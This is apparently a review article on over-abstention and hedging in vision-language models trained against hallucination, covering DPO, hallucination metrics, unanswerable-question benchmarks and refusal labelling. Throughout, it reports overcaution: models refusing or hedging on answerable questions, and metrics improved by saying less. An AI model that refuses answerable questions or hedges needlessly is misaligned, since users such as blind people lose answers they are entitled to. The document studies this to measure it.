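# Over-abstention and hedging in vision-language models after training against hallucination

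## What over-abstention and hedging are

A vision-language model (VLM) takes an image and text as input and produces text, for example to describe a photograph, read a label or answer a question about a picture. A hallucination is a statement about the image that the image does not support, and developers often train VLMs to produce fewer of them. This training can improve what the model extracts from the image, but it can also make the model commit to less, through over-abstention or hedging. An over-abstaining model declines to answer a question it could have answered correctly, while a hedging model answers but weakens its answer with wording such as "appears to be" or "possibly".

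In *Aligning Large Multimodal Models with Factually Augmented RLHF*, Sun, Shen and colleagues (2023) showed LLaVA, an early open-source VLM, a photograph of a fire hydrant with a yellow cap and asked what colour the cap was. LLaVA wrongly answered red. The table illustrates the difference by comparing that answer with four invented responses to the same question.

| Response | Type | Cost to the user |
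|---|---|---|
| "The cap is yellow." | Correct answer | None |
| "The fire hydrant cap in the picture is red." | Wrong answer | A false belief, with no warning attached |
| "The cap appears to be yellow." | Hedged correct answer | The right colour, plus a doubt to resolve or ignore |
| "The image does not show what colour the cap is." | Refusal | No answer |
| "I can't tell the colour from this image, but the cap is yellow." | Mixed response | Two messages that contradict each other |

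The wrong answer does most harm to someone who cannot check it, such as a blind person asking about a photograph. The refusal leaves that person no better informed, and it is also, strictly, a false statement about the image, since the cap is in plain view. In *Drawing the Line*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) approximate what users want by scoring a correct response +1, a refusal 0 and an incorrect response −1. Their scale has no score for hedged or mixed responses, and it gives equal weight to the harm of a wrong answer and the benefit of a right one. Real users differ in how they weigh mistakes against detail. In *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning*, Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues (2018) cite a study in which some visually impaired people preferred captions that cover more of the scene and others preferred captions with fewer mistakes.

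A hedge is harder to evaluate. If the cap is in deep shadow, "appears to be yellow" gives the user accurate information about how clear the evidence is. In full daylight the phrase adds nothing, and if a model attaches it to every answer, the user can't tell which answers deserve doubt. A mixed response contains both refusal language and a substantive attempt to answer, so the user has to decide which part to believe.

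The hydrant question is answerable because the image supports an answer, whether or not a given model can find it. A question is unanswerable when the image lacks the evidence to settle it, the evidence is ambiguous, or the question assumes something false. "Who last painted this hydrant?" would usually be unanswerable. Abstention means withholding an answer. It is the right behaviour for unanswerable questions and a fault only when the model could have answered. A model's conservativeness is how readily it withholds or weakens its answers. A model can become more conservative without getting better at telling answerable questions from unanswerable ones.

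### How a VLM produces text, and why it hallucinates

*Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models* (Li, Du and colleagues, 2023) describes a typical VLM as having three parts. A vision encoder converts the image into lists of numbers that represent its content. An alignment network translates those numbers into a form that the language model can take as input. The language model then writes the reply one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, by assigning a probability to every possible next token and choosing among them. Both the image and the text so far influence each choice.

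A model's caption sometimes follows common patterns in language instead of the image. Rohrbach and colleagues give the example of a caption that read "A plate of food with broccoli and a fork" for an image with no fork. A separate model that predicted objects from the image alone guessed bowl, broccoli, carrot and dining table, while a model given only the preceding words predicted "fork" first. Li and colleagues found a similar pattern in four VLMs. Roughly half of the objects that each one hallucinated were among the ten most common objects in MSCOCO, a large collection of captioned everyday photographs from which developers had built much of the training data.

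Sun and colleagues point to another cause in how developers teach VLMs to answer questions. Developers usually train the model to imitate example answers, but whoever writes those answers does not know what this particular model can make out in the image. If an example answer names a detail the model cannot detect, imitating it teaches the model to guess.

### Training against hallucination

Preference training is meant to correct this using the model's own output. A developer gives the model an image and a prompt and samples two or more responses. A human or machine labeller then marks which response the image supports better, and training makes the preferred response more likely relative to the rejected one.

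The labellers' instructions strongly affect whether caution is rewarded. Sun and colleagues collected 10,000 comparisons from crowdworkers, whom they told to put honesty before helpfulness. If only one response contained a hallucination, workers were to choose the other. They were to choose the more helpful response only when neither did. Under that rule, a correct answer such as "The cap is yellow" beats a refusal, as it should. But the rule rewards caution whenever the fuller response contains an error, so a five-sentence description with one wrong detail loses to a single safe sentence, however much else the description got right.

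Other teams build the pairs by correcting the model's responses. *RLHF-V* (Yu, Yao and colleagues, 2023) used human annotators to make the corrections. *Beyond Hallucinations* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2023) used GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI, to compare each description with detailed human annotations of the image and rewrite the parts that did not match. The corrected text became the preferred response, and the original became the rejected one.

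Older methods first fit a separate reward model to the comparisons and then use reinforcement learning to raise the VLM's reward. Sun and colleagues worked this way. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed that a developer can skip the reward model and train on the pairs directly. Their method, direct preference optimization (DPO), minimises the following loss, written here with an image among the inputs:

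$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\Big[\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\rho(y_w) - \rho(y_l)]\big)\Big], \qquad \rho(y) = \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid v,x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid v,x)}$$

- $v$ is the image and $x$ the text prompt.
- $y_w$ is the preferred response and $y_l$ the rejected one.
- $\mathcal{D}$ is the dataset of such pairs, and $\mathbb{E}$ takes the average over it.
- $\pi_\theta$ is the model in training, and $\theta$ stands for its adjustable parameters. $\pi_\theta(y\mid v,x)$ is the probability that it assigns to the whole response $y$.
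- $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference model, normally a frozen copy of the model from before this training.
- $\rho(y)$ compares the two models on one response. It is positive if training has made $y$ more probable than it was under the reference model, and negative if training has made it less probable.
- $\beta$ is a positive number that sets how strongly the loss holds the model to the reference.
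- $\sigma$ is the logistic function, $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$, which turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, and $\log$ is the natural logarithm.

When training starts, the two models are identical, so $\rho$ is 0 for both responses, the expression inside $\sigma$ is 0, and the loss is $-\log 0.5$, or about 0.693. If training then doubles the probability of the preferred response and halves that of the rejected one, with $\beta=0.1$, the expression inside $\sigma$ rises to about 0.139 and the loss falls to about 0.626. Each update gives the most weight to pairs that the model still ranks in the wrong order. The reference model helps keep the trained model from drifting too far from its starting point, which *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) describes as a constraint built into the loss.

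The formula doesn't include the labeller's reason for preferring $y_w$. If the preferred responses tend to be shorter or vaguer as well as better grounded, training favours brevity and vagueness along with grounding. Zhao and colleagues ran into a version of this problem when their preferred responses were in GPT-4's style and their rejected ones in the VLM's own. Training on those pairs eventually made the model repeat the same word or sentence. The repetition stopped once GPT-4 had rewritten both sets of responses in one style.

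The same indifference allows DPO to increase hedging, and it can also produce mixed responses, in which the model refuses but still answers. *When Visual Evidence Is Insufficient* (Suresh, Dayal and colleagues, 2026) tested models after DPO intended to improve refusal on unanswerable questions. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the highest rate of mixed responses across two prompt conditions rose from 5.3% to 24.1%. For InternVL3-8B, it barely changed (2.4% before, 2.1% after), so the effect depends on the model as well as the method.

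### What the hallucination measures count

Four measures recur in this literature, and they differ in how easily a more cautious model can improve its score.

CHAIR, which Rohrbach and colleagues introduced, checks the objects in a caption against a list of those actually in the image. Its per-object version is the share of mentioned objects that are wrong, and its per-sentence version is the share of captions with at least one wrong object. AMBER, from Wang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *AMBER*, asks for descriptions of 1,004 annotated images and also includes yes/no questions. It reports a version of CHAIR alongside object coverage, the share of the objects in an image that the description mentions:

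$$\text{CHAIR} = \frac{\text{wrong objects mentioned}}{\text{all objects mentioned}} \qquad \text{Cover} = \frac{\text{correct objects mentioned}}{\text{all objects in the image}}$$

The denominators matter. Take an image with ten annotated objects. A description that mentions eight objects, six of them correctly, scores 25% on CHAIR and 60% on coverage. A description that names two objects, both correctly, has a perfect CHAIR of 0% and a coverage of 20%. (CHAIR figures from different benchmarks are not directly comparable. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Multimodal LLMs via Object-aware Preference Optimization* (2025) notes that AMBER averages over images, whereas the usual calculation on MSCOCO pools the objects first.)

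POPE, from Li and colleagues, replaces free description with questions such as "Is there a chair in the image?" Half of the objects it asks about are present. MMHal-Bench, from Sun and colleagues, has 96 open-ended questions. Its LLM judge, a text-only version of GPT-4, scored responses using a list of the objects in the image and a human-written answer. Its judgements of whether a response contained a hallucination matched human judgements in 94% of cases.

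CHAIR is the easiest of these to improve by omission. Rohrbach and colleagues compare two captions for one photograph. "A woman talking on a cell phone while sitting on a bench" scores 0.33, because there is no bench. "A woman is talking on a cell phone" scores 0. Dropping the bench is a real improvement, but "A woman" would also score 0. Caption length also affects the score. Li and colleagues asked LLaVA for "a short caption" and then for "a brief description" of the same kind of images. The second prompt produced captions about 40% longer, and the share of wrong objects rose from 10.5% to 18.8%.

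In the AMBER paper, Wang and colleagues cut finished responses off at different lengths and scored what remained. The shorter versions contained fewer hallucinations but also mentioned fewer of the objects in the image. Truncation cannot improve a model's perception, so the whole gain came from saying less. AMBER's coverage measure shows how many objects were left out, but the benchmark's own combined score does not include it. *PruneHal* (2025), a paper on reducing hallucination, also omits coverage and reports the benchmark's three other measures for descriptions.

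Sun and colleagues acknowledge that short or evasive responses can score well on MMHal-Bench, and they recommend also running a general helpfulness benchmark. POPE is harder to game this way, because a model that answered "no" to every question would never assert a missing object but would get only half the questions right. After preference training, the smaller of their two models improved on MMHal-Bench, where its average score rose from 1.76 to 2.05, but its F1 score on POPE, which combines precision and recall on "yes" answers, fell from 82.7 to 81.5. It also answered "yes" to fewer POPE questions, 41.8% compared with 47.1% before. The changes on POPE are small, but they suggest a more conservative model.

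A wider comparison suggests the pattern is common. Fazli, Mansouri and colleagues (2026), in *Does Playing it Safe Count as Faithfulness?*, tested six methods that reduce hallucination by changing how a finished model generates text. They use the term "risk suppression" for a drop in unsupported claims that occurs because the model commits to less about the image. Hallucination and coverage moved together, with a correlation of 0.70 on AMBER and an equivalent figure of 0.73 on CHAIR. Two methods lowered CHAIR without losing object recall, but none reduced hallucinations and raised recall at once. Six methods make a small sample, and none involved retraining, so the result shows that a model can score better on these hallucination measures by committing to less, but not how often training has this effect.

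A model can avoid this trade-off by extracting more from the image. In the original AMBER results, GPT-4V had the lowest CHAIR of nine models (4.6%) and the highest coverage (67.1%). Qwen-VL came close on CHAIR at 5.5% but covered only 49.4% of objects.

### Two standards for a justified refusal

A refusal can be justified because the image lacks the evidence needed to answer, or because the particular model cannot extract evidence that is there. In *Drawing the Line*, Wang and colleagues describe these as two boundaries, and their training method, InBoL, uses both. The extrinsic information boundary is the limit of what the image contains, and the intrinsic information boundary is the limit of what the model knows or can perceive.

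A refusal can be needless by the extrinsic standard but sensible by the intrinsic one. One MMHal-Bench question is how many oysters are visible in a photograph of five. LLaVA answered three. Suppose another model replies that it cannot tell. The refusal is needless by the extrinsic standard, because anyone looking at the photograph can count five oysters. But suppose this model gets the number right only twice when made to answer ten times. On the +1, 0, −1 scale, an answer scores 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6 on average and a refusal scores 0, so the refusal is sensible by the intrinsic standard.

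If the model would be right with probability $p$, answering has an expected score of $2p-1$, so it beats refusing whenever $p$ is above one half. The threshold is one half because the scale penalizes a wrong answer as much as it rewards a right one. Someone reading a medicine label would want a much higher threshold, because a wrong answer there does far more harm than a right answer does good.

A refusal is over-abstention only if it fails both standards, meaning that the image contains the answer and the model could have given it. The false-abstention rate, which is the share of answerable questions on which a model abstains, applies only the extrinsic standard. It therefore includes refusals where the model could not have answered, like the one about the oysters, and can overstate over-abstention. The intrinsic boundary is awkward to measure. Wang and colleagues estimate it by sampling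 several answers to each question and counting how many are right. The boundary also differs between models, so a refusal that would be over-abstention in a strong model can be appropriate in a weaker one.

The wording of a refusal rarely shows which boundary the model has reached. Wang and colleagues trained a small classifier on the model's internal state at the first generated token, and it distinguished the two kinds of missing information with high accuracy. The finding is suggestive, but the questions beyond the extrinsic boundary were mismatched with their images or written by GPT-4o, while the others came from existing datasets. The classifier may have detected differences in the questions themselves rather than in the kind of information missing.

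### Refusal on safety grounds

A VLM may also decline because a request looks harmful. For example, a model asked for the dose printed on a legible medicine label might refuse, saying it cannot give medical advice. Better perception would not change this outcome, because the model can already read the label. The refusal comes from the model's safety training or its instructions, so a test of visual caution needs to count such refusals separately.

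A single response can cite both a lack of evidence and a safety concern. Sun and colleagues asked their trained model about the gender of the person riding a motorcycle in an image where nobody was riding it. The model replied that the image did not provide enough information, then warned that assumptions about gender could be harmful. It mentioned that the motorcycle was parked but never said plainly that there was no rider.

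Suresh and colleagues separate refusals that cite insufficient evidence, refusals that cite safety and generic refusals that give no clear reason. They found that, in at least some models, an instruction about harm can cause refusals that cite missing evidence. In one experiment, they took 900 harmless but unanswerable questions and told the models to refuse unsafe requests and answer safe ones normally. When that instruction came before the question, InternVL3-2B's refusal rate rose from 13.9% to 27.1%, but only 1.3% of its responses cited safety. Most of the additional refusals cited missing evidence, even though the images and questions had not changed. Qwen2.5-VL-7B's refusal rate showed no clear change under the same instruction.

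## Choosing answerable and unanswerable test questions

A test of caution needs both answerable and unanswerable questions. A model that refuses every question gets a perfect score if all the questions are unanswerable, and one that answers everything looks just as good if they are all answerable, because it never abstains when it shouldn't. The test also needs to report the false-abstention rate on the answerable questions separately from abstention recall, which is the share of unanswerable questions on which the model abstains.

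A test made up only of questions that a model should refuse or correct would miss any drop in its score on questions it should simply answer. In *Knowing What Not to Answer*, Kim, Jang and Kim (2026) fine-tuned a small VLM, InternVL3-2B, only on questions that contained something to refuse or correct. Its average score on single questions of this kind rose from 25% to 88%, but its score on questions it should simply have answered fell from 77% to 38%.

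It also helps to ask both kinds of question about the same image. If the answerable questions came with sharp photographs and the unanswerable ones with blurred photographs, a model could do well by judging sharpness alone. In *TUBench* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), annotators wrote equal numbers of both kinds for each photograph. One photograph shows a living room with books in the cabinet under the television. A model can tell from it whether the room has at least two windows, but not whether any of the books are novels, because the titles and covers are too unclear to read.

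Testers can also score each pair as a unit, which Miyai, Yang and colleagues (2024) call dual accuracy in *Unsolvable Problem Detection*. A model gets credit only if it answers the ordinary question correctly and also withholds an answer on its unanswerable counterpart, so a model that always answers or always refuses scores zero. LLaVA-1.5 answered 74.4% of one set of ordinary multiple-choice questions correctly when given a prompt suited to them, but its dual accuracy was 0.6% when the counterpart was the same question with the right option removed. The figures for GPT-4V were 80.0% and 49.0%. Low dual accuracy doesn't show which half of the pair the model got wrong, so testers still need the two separate rates.

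### Where unanswerable questions come from

*Unanswerable Questions about Images and Texts* (2021) recounts that early researchers often made unanswerable questions by pairing a question with a random image, but He et al. object that these questions are so unrelated to the picture that models spot them easily. Recognizing that a question about a bus doesn't fit a photograph of a kitchen is a different skill from recognizing that the number on a bus is too blurred to read. Later datasets use several other methods.

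One way to choose test questions is to collect them from people who need the answers. *VizWiz Grand Challenge* (Gurari, Li and colleagues, 2018) released 31,173 questions that blind people had recorded on their phones after taking a photograph. Ten crowdworkers responded to each question, and they could reply that the image was too poor or that it did not contain the answer. At least half of the ten did so for 28.63% of the questions. For example, one person asked for an expiration date, and the workers agreed that the question could not be answered from the photograph. Another asked whether a foundation contained sunscreen, and the answer was yes.

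Every question in VizWiz came from someone who needed the answer, but whether it can be answered depends heavily on the quality of the photograph. Gurari and colleagues trained a classifier to identify the unanswerable questions from the images alone, and it reached an average precision of 64, compared with roughly 30 for random guessing. Adding the question raised the figure only to 71.7. Each photograph also comes with only one question, so a tester who wants both an answerable and an unanswerable question about the same photograph has to write the second one.

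A second method is to take a question that people have already answered and alter the question or its image so that it may become unanswerable. For *UNK-VQA*, Guo, Jiao and colleagues (2023) altered about 10,000 items from VQA v2, a standard collection of questions about everyday photographs. They replaced a noun in the question (a bridge became a tunnel), negated the question, swapped in a similar image, masked the relevant object, or covered that object with another patch of the same image. At least three annotators then judged each result. Many questions were still answerable, so UNK-VQA contains both kinds. When annotators called a question unanswerable, the most common reason was that it was unclear. This is a weakness because a model may refuse an unclear question without noticing that anything is missing from the image.

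Miyai and colleagues changed multiple-choice questions instead. The first version of their benchmark, MM-UPD, has 2,095 unanswerable items: 820 with the correct option removed, 919 with options taken from a different question, and 356 with a mismatched image. One mismatched example pairs an exam question about where an artefact was dug up with a picture of Pikachu. The removed-option items need care, because the image may still contain the answer. Suppose a photograph shows a blue car and the options are red, green and white. The model should reject the options, and Miyai and colleagues also accept "blue" as a response. A model that says it can't tell the colour would pass too, even though the colour is plainly visible.

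TUBench relies mostly on questions that people wrote or edited. It has 1,203 answerable and 1,151 unanswerable questions about photographs, code screenshots, geometry diagrams and tables. To write unanswerable questions about the photographs, annotators asked about details that were hidden, too indistinct, outside the frame or impossible to measure, such as whether the television screen is larger than 15 inches. In the code screenshots, the output may depend on a random number or on a variable whose value is cut off. A question is unanswerable in TUBench if an average person could not answer it from the image, even if someone who had been there would know.

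*MoHoBench* (Zhu, Duan et al., 2025) contains 12,158 free-form questions, written by VLMs, about 2,334 images. The questions are of four types: those that need outside context, those with false premises, subjective ones and vague ones. One question is why a group of elephants has gathered by the water. Zhu and colleagues kept only questions that at least three of five strong models had tried to answer. This makes the set demanding, but the average refusal rate of 21.3% across 28 models partly reflects this selection. About a third of the questions are subjective, so refusals to answer them may have nothing to do with visual evidence. Because every question is unanswerable, *MoHoBench* cannot measure false abstention, and a model that refused everything would get the highest possible refusal rate.

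Real requests often mix answerable and unanswerable parts. Kim and colleagues found 250 such questions in VizWiz. They built KoNA to test how models handle this mix, with three questions for each of its 3,100 images: one that calls for a refusal or correction, a compound question that adds an answerable part, and a version in which every part is answerable. One compound question asks for the shape of a small spice jar and the brand name on its label. The shape is visible but the brand is illegible, so a good response gives the shape and declines to name the brand. One of their fine-tuned models declined to name the brand but also left out the shape. Labeling the whole response "refused" or "answered" would hide this partial over-abstention. Two of KoNA's five categories, unsafe requests and physical tasks that a VLM can't perform, do not test visual caution.

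### When the evidence includes retrieved text

Some VLMs answer with the help of documents or images fetched by a search system. Testers can pair answerable and unanswerable questions unusually cleanly in this setting by keeping the question and image fixed and changing only the fetched material. *Benchmarking Deflection and Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models* (Moratelli, Davis and colleagues, 2026) did this with 2,775 questions in a benchmark called VLM-DeflectionBench. It tested each model on every question under four conditions: no fetched material, only the right material, a mixture of right and misleading material, and only misleading material. The researchers instructed the models to rely on the material provided.

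Every question should be answerable with only the right material, because Moratelli and colleagues had discarded any question that all four of their screening models got wrong with it. Claude Sonnet 4 still declined 42.6% of the questions, while GPT-5 declined 14.3%. With only misleading material, where declining is correct, Claude Sonnet 4 declined 87.0% and GPT-5 61.2%. A test that used only the misleading material would have ranked Claude Sonnet 4 well ahead without showing how often it declines questions it should be able to answer.

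Giving a single model stricter instructions illustrates the same point. Moratelli and colleagues compared a prompt that had no instruction about refusing with one that required refusal unless the material fully supported the answer. With misleading material, the stricter prompt raised Mistral-Small-3.1's refusal rate from 57.6% to 98.2%, which looks like a success. With mixed material, which still contained the right evidence, it raised the refusal rate from 16.9% to 89.9% and lowered accuracy from 57.7% to 9.2%.

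### Cues that give the label away

Even a balanced test can fail if the wording of the question or the look of the image reveals which questions are unanswerable. In September 2026, He and Chen (2026) checked four benchmarks for such cues in *From Knowing to Abstaining*. They gave Qwen2.5-VL-7B either the question or the image alone and recorded the model's internal state just before it would have replied. They then trained a small classifier, called a probe, to predict from that state whether the question was answerable, and scored it only on items held out from training. If neither the question nor the image contains a cue on its own, the probe should do no better than always guessing the more common label.

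| Benchmark or part | Accuracy from the question alone | Accuracy from the image alone |
|---|---|---|
| MM-UPD, all | 90.17% | 54.37% |
| MM-UPD, correct option removed | 99.84% | 57.40% |
| MM-UPD, options from another question | 98.10% | 50.00% |
| MM-UPD, mismatched image | 50.01% | 74.71% |
| TUBench, all | 68.71% | 60.88% |
| TUBench, photographs | 77.93% | 50.13% |
| TUBench, tables | 50.00% | 99.67% |
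| UNK-VQA, all | 54.04% | 52.59% |
| VAD-R (He and Chen's own benchmark) | 48.22% | 47.56% |

The TUBench tables have the most obvious cue. TUBench makes these questions unanswerable by obscuring cells that hold necessary numbers, so the probe only had to detect a damaged table. In MM-UPD, the cue is in the options. When they belong to another question, a reader can see the mismatch without the image, as Miyai and colleagues intended. The high score on these items means they don't test vision, which is a different fault from an accidental giveaway.

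The table also shows that pairing removes cues only from the half of the input that the pair shares, so the tester still has to check the other half. In TUBench's photographs, answerable and unanswerable questions share an image, so the probe can't tell them apart from the image alone, but it can use differences in wording. The pattern reverses in the TUBench tables and MM-UPD's mismatched images, where the pairs share a question and differ in the image.

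A probe's success shows that a cue exists, but a VLM that has never seen the labels may not use it. A model trained to refuse is more likely to. If its training questions share the test questions' wording patterns, it can learn to refuse questions about screen sizes or book titles regardless of the image. Its abstention recall would then improve with no gain in perception.

He and Chen built VAD-R to avoid these cues, using unedited photographs from DOCCI, a collection with long, detailed descriptions. They filtered the questions in three stages:

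1. A large VLM wrote candidate questions about counting, text, visual attributes and location. An initial quality check left 30,386.
2. A probe tried to predict answerability from the question alone. He and Chen kept roughly the third of the questions that the probe found hardest, which left 8,357, of which 4,066 were supposedly unanswerable.
3. Another VLM compared each of those 4,066 questions with its image. Only 926 passed, and He and Chen added 926 answerable questions to balance them.

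The last stage rejected more than three quarters of the supposedly unanswerable questions, which suggests that machine-written questions need checking before use. One question that survived asks what number appears on a blue billboard that is too far away and out of focus to read. A human reviewer then examined 100 test questions, both answerable and unanswerable, and found 93 correctly annotated, six wrong and one borderline.

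VAD-R's near-chance scores are encouraging, but they may somewhat overstate how free of cues it is. The filter and the final check both used the internal states of Qwen2.5-VL-7B, so another model might detect cues that it misses. The final check also had only 300 training questions, compared with 15,245 for MM-UPD. An obvious cue would probably still have shown up, since 400 questions were enough to reveal cues in the TUBench tables.

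### Asking a question and asking whether it is answerable

Some test prompts encourage refusal more than others, and this difference can change the result more than the choice of model does. He and Chen tested 11 VLMs on VAD-R with a direct prompt, which contained only the question, and a judgement prompt, which asked whether a viewer could reliably answer the question from the image and allowed only "yes" or "no". The table shows the share of unanswerable questions that models recognized as unanswerable, by abstaining or replying "no", and the share of answerable questions that they treated as answerable.

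| Model | Unanswerable recognized: direct | Unanswerable recognized: judgement | Answerable accepted: direct | Answerable accepted: judgement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight open models, average | 11.4% | 78.0% | 100.0% | 77.2% |
| Three closed models, average | 16.3% | 94.9% | 98.0% | 68.4% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 11.9% | 89.4% | 100.0% | 90.1% |
| Gemini-3.8-Flash | 22.5% | 96.7% | 97.4% | 76.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 14.6% | 98.7% | 96.7% | 38.4% |

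Under the direct prompt, the models rarely abstained. The closed models' false-abstention rate averaged 2.0%, but they also tried to answer more than 80% of the unanswerable questions. A model that almost never abstains will have a low false-abstention rate however badly it judges the evidence. GPT-5.4-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 look nearly identical on this test.

The two models differ under the judgement prompt. Half of the questions were unanswerable, and GPT-5.4-mini replied "no" to about half. Claude Haiku 4.5 replied "no" to about 80%, including 61.6% of the answerable ones. Its near-perfect recall is therefore due in good part to a general tendency to say no. This tendency did not show under the direct prompt because that prompt gave the model no reason to consider abstaining. An instruction such as "say so if you can't tell", which a developer might add to a product, could bring out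 the same tendency in ordinary use.

A "no" to the judgement prompt is not an over-abstention, because the model has not withheld an answer and may be right that it would get the question wrong. A tester can check this by asking the question directly, since models attempt nearly every answerable question under the direct prompt. If the model then answers correctly, its judgement that the question was unanswerable was too cautious even for its own abilities.

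He and Chen also found that the models' internal states contained information about whether a question was answerable that their direct answers didn't reflect. Under the direct prompt, a score computed from the internal state of Qwen2.5-VL-3B ranked a random answerable question above a random unanswerable one about 90% of the time, but the model abstained on only 13.3% of the unanswerable ones. Their training method, Rep2Act, is designed to make the model's answers reflect that information.

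Other wordings fall between these two prompts. Miyai and colleagues compared plain multiple-choice questions with versions that offered "None of the above" or that told the model when to choose it. They changed the ordinary questions in the same way to keep the comparison fair. For questions whose correct option was missing, the extra option raised LLaVA-1.5's dual accuracy from 0.6% to 38.8% but lowered LLaVA-NeXT-34B's from 53.2% to 29.9%. Because no single wording can represent the rest, a test should at least report results for both the direct prompt and one that offers abstention.

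### Why the answerable questions must be hard

Excess caution shows up on questions where the image gives sufficient evidence but using it takes some effort, as with small print, a partly hidden object or a slightly blurred sign. "What animal is this?" beside a close-up of a dog is too easy to reveal much. Requests to describe an image are also poor tests, because even a very cautious model can say less and will almost never refuse. It will therefore appear to have no false abstentions.

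The answerable questions also have to be as difficult as the unanswerable ones. In VAD-R, 52% of the unanswerable questions concern something too small or low in resolution, and 44% something hidden (a question can have more than one label). If a tester paired these with answerable questions about large objects in plain view, a model that refused whenever the relevant detail was small or partly covered would score perfectly on both sets but be useless for reading a medicine label. Including answerable questions about small but readable details would lower that model's score.

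*Unanswerable Questions about Images and Texts* observes that sighted people would presumably ask mostly about things they could not easily make out. Blind users ask about whatever their camera captured. Their photographs are often blurred or badly framed, but crowdworkers could still answer most of the questions in VizWiz.

Existing datasets contain usable hard cases. In UNK-VQA, 311 of the 807 questions with a masked object remained answerable, according to He and Chen's count. In VizWiz, a tester could look for questions where a few of the ten workers gave up but most of the others agreed on an answer. For new photographs, the simplest method is to write a hard answerable question alongside each unanswerable one. For example, a tester could pair a question about an illegible distant billboard with one about the nearest sign whose small lettering a careful reader can make out.

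### Building a balanced set

The following steps would produce a set suited to comparing a model before and after training against hallucination.

1. Collect about 500 varied photographs, including some that ordinary users took. Avoid images and questions that the developer used in training.
2. Write one answerable and one unanswerable question for each photograph, on the same topic and in similar wording. Cover details that are too small, hidden, outside the frame or blurred, along with some false premises. Leave out matters of taste.
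3. Make at least half of the answerable questions hard, and mark which ones they are.
4. Have two people answer every question independently at the resolution the model will receive. Keep an answerable question only if they agree on the answer, and an unanswerable one only if both say that the image can't settle it or that the premise is false.
5. Train one simple classifier on the questions alone and another on the images alone. If either predicts answerability clearly better than chance, rewrite or replace the items that it finds easiest, then train a fresh classifier to check the result.
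6. Run every question with a direct prompt and again with a prompt that invites abstention, and report the results separately.
7. Add compound questions and safety-related requests as separate sets, so that they don't blur the two main rates.

The figure of 500 comes from the size of change worth detecting. Suppose the tester wants to detect a 5-percentage-point rise in the false-abstention rate, with an 80% chance of success and the usual 5% significance level. If both versions of the model answer the same questions, the number of answerable questions needed is approximately

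$$n \approx \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\, d}{\delta^2} \approx \frac{7.85\,d}{\delta^2}$$

where $\delta$ is the rise (0.05) and $d$ is the share of questions on which one version abstains and the other doesn't. The numbers 1.96 and 0.84 come from the normal distribution and correspond to the chosen significance level and chance of success.

If the trained model newly refuses 10% of the questions and newly answers 5%, the refusal rate rises by 5 points, $d$ is 0.15, and the test needs about 470 answerable questions. If it newly refuses 6% and newly answers 1%, the rise is the same but $d$ is 0.07, and 220 questions are enough. If the two versions are tested on different questions, detecting a rise from 10% to 15% would take about 680 answerable questions for each version.

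VAD-R's test split has only 150 answerable questions. With $d$ at 0.15, it could reliably detect a rise of about 9 points but would often miss a 5-point rise. KoNA's test split has 1,500 fully answerable questions, enough to detect a rise of about 3 points. These figures assume one answerable question per image. Questions about the same image tend to succeed or fail together, so using several per image increases the number needed. With three per image and a correlation of 0.2 between their outcomes, detecting a 5-point rise would take about 660 questions instead of 470.

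## Sorting responses into answers, refusals and mixtures

To calculate a false-abstention rate, a tester has to decide which responses are refusals. Many are easy to classify, but some give an answer while warning that it may be wrong. For example, a user might photograph a pill bottle and ask what is in it, and the model might reply, "The label is blurred, so I cannot be sure, but it looks like aspirin." Researchers label such replies in different ways, and a model's measured refusal rate can change greatly with the labelling rule even when the responses stay the same.

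In *Knowing When Not to Answer*, Madhusudhan, Yadav and Lacoste (2026) present MM-AQA, a benchmark of 2,079 questions about exam problems and long documents. They made nearly half of the questions unanswerable by altering the image, the document or the wording. In one experiment, they asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to rate its confidence in each answer from 1 to 5. They counted answers rated at or below a threshold as abstentions, and tried four thresholds on the same responses. The table gives the results for the 553 exam questions, with false-abstention rates calculated from the published figures.

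| Ratings counted as abstention | Abstention recall | False-abstention rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.5% | 0% |
| 1 or 2 | 14.2% | 3% |
| 1 to 3 | 26.5% | 8% |
| 1 to 4 | 58.9% | 34% |

Moving from the lowest threshold to the highest turned 101 answers to answerable questions into abstentions, and about 39 of those answers were correct.

### Four labelling rules

Most tests have no confidence ratings, so the tester has to classify responses by their wording. Madhusudhan and colleagues generally search each response for any of a set of phrases that signal abstention, ignoring capitalization. This takes little computation and gives the same result every time. It works best when the prompt specifies the wording, as one of theirs did by telling models to say "I Don't Know" if they were unsure.

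Phrase matching is less reliable when models choose their own words. "I can't see a chair" is a good answer to "Is there a chair?", but a list of refusal phrases containing "can't see" would count it as a refusal. A list containing "unknown" would also misclassify a correct reading of a sign for the Tomb of the Unknown Soldier. The result also depends on which part of the response the tester searches. If a model writes an explanation and then a final answer, a tester who searches both could find a doubt in the explanation and overlook a definite final answer.

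An LLM judge can use the context to avoid these mistakes. *TRAPSBench* (Pramono, Cai and Kulkarni, 2026) tested models on 1,404 matched pairs of physics questions about simulated videos, with one answerable and one unanswerable question in each pair. Three LLM judges read each response without seeing the video and voted on whether it abstained. Their instructions, adapted from a benchmark for text-only models, were meant to catch subtle expressions of uncertainty. But a judge still needs a rule for hedged answers. A judge looking for commitment would count the aspirin reply as an answer because it names a drug, while one looking for uncertainty would count it as an abstention.

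For MoHoBench, Zhu and colleagues told their judge to count two kinds of refusal. In an explicit refusal, the model says directly that it can't answer. In an implicit refusal, it signals uncertainty without giving a definitive answer, for example by beginning "This is a complex question...". They included implicit refusals because models often respond to subjective questions this way. The definition also covers some hedged answers, such as "it looks like aspirin", which is arguably not definitive.

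Suresh and colleagues use four labels. A response is an attempted answer if it gives or commits to an answer, even if it hedges or also contains refusal language. The other three labels are the kinds of refusal described earlier: evidence-based, safety and generic. Evidence-based refusals include those that point to an ambiguous question or an unsupported premise. A separate flag marks mixed responses, whichever label they receive.

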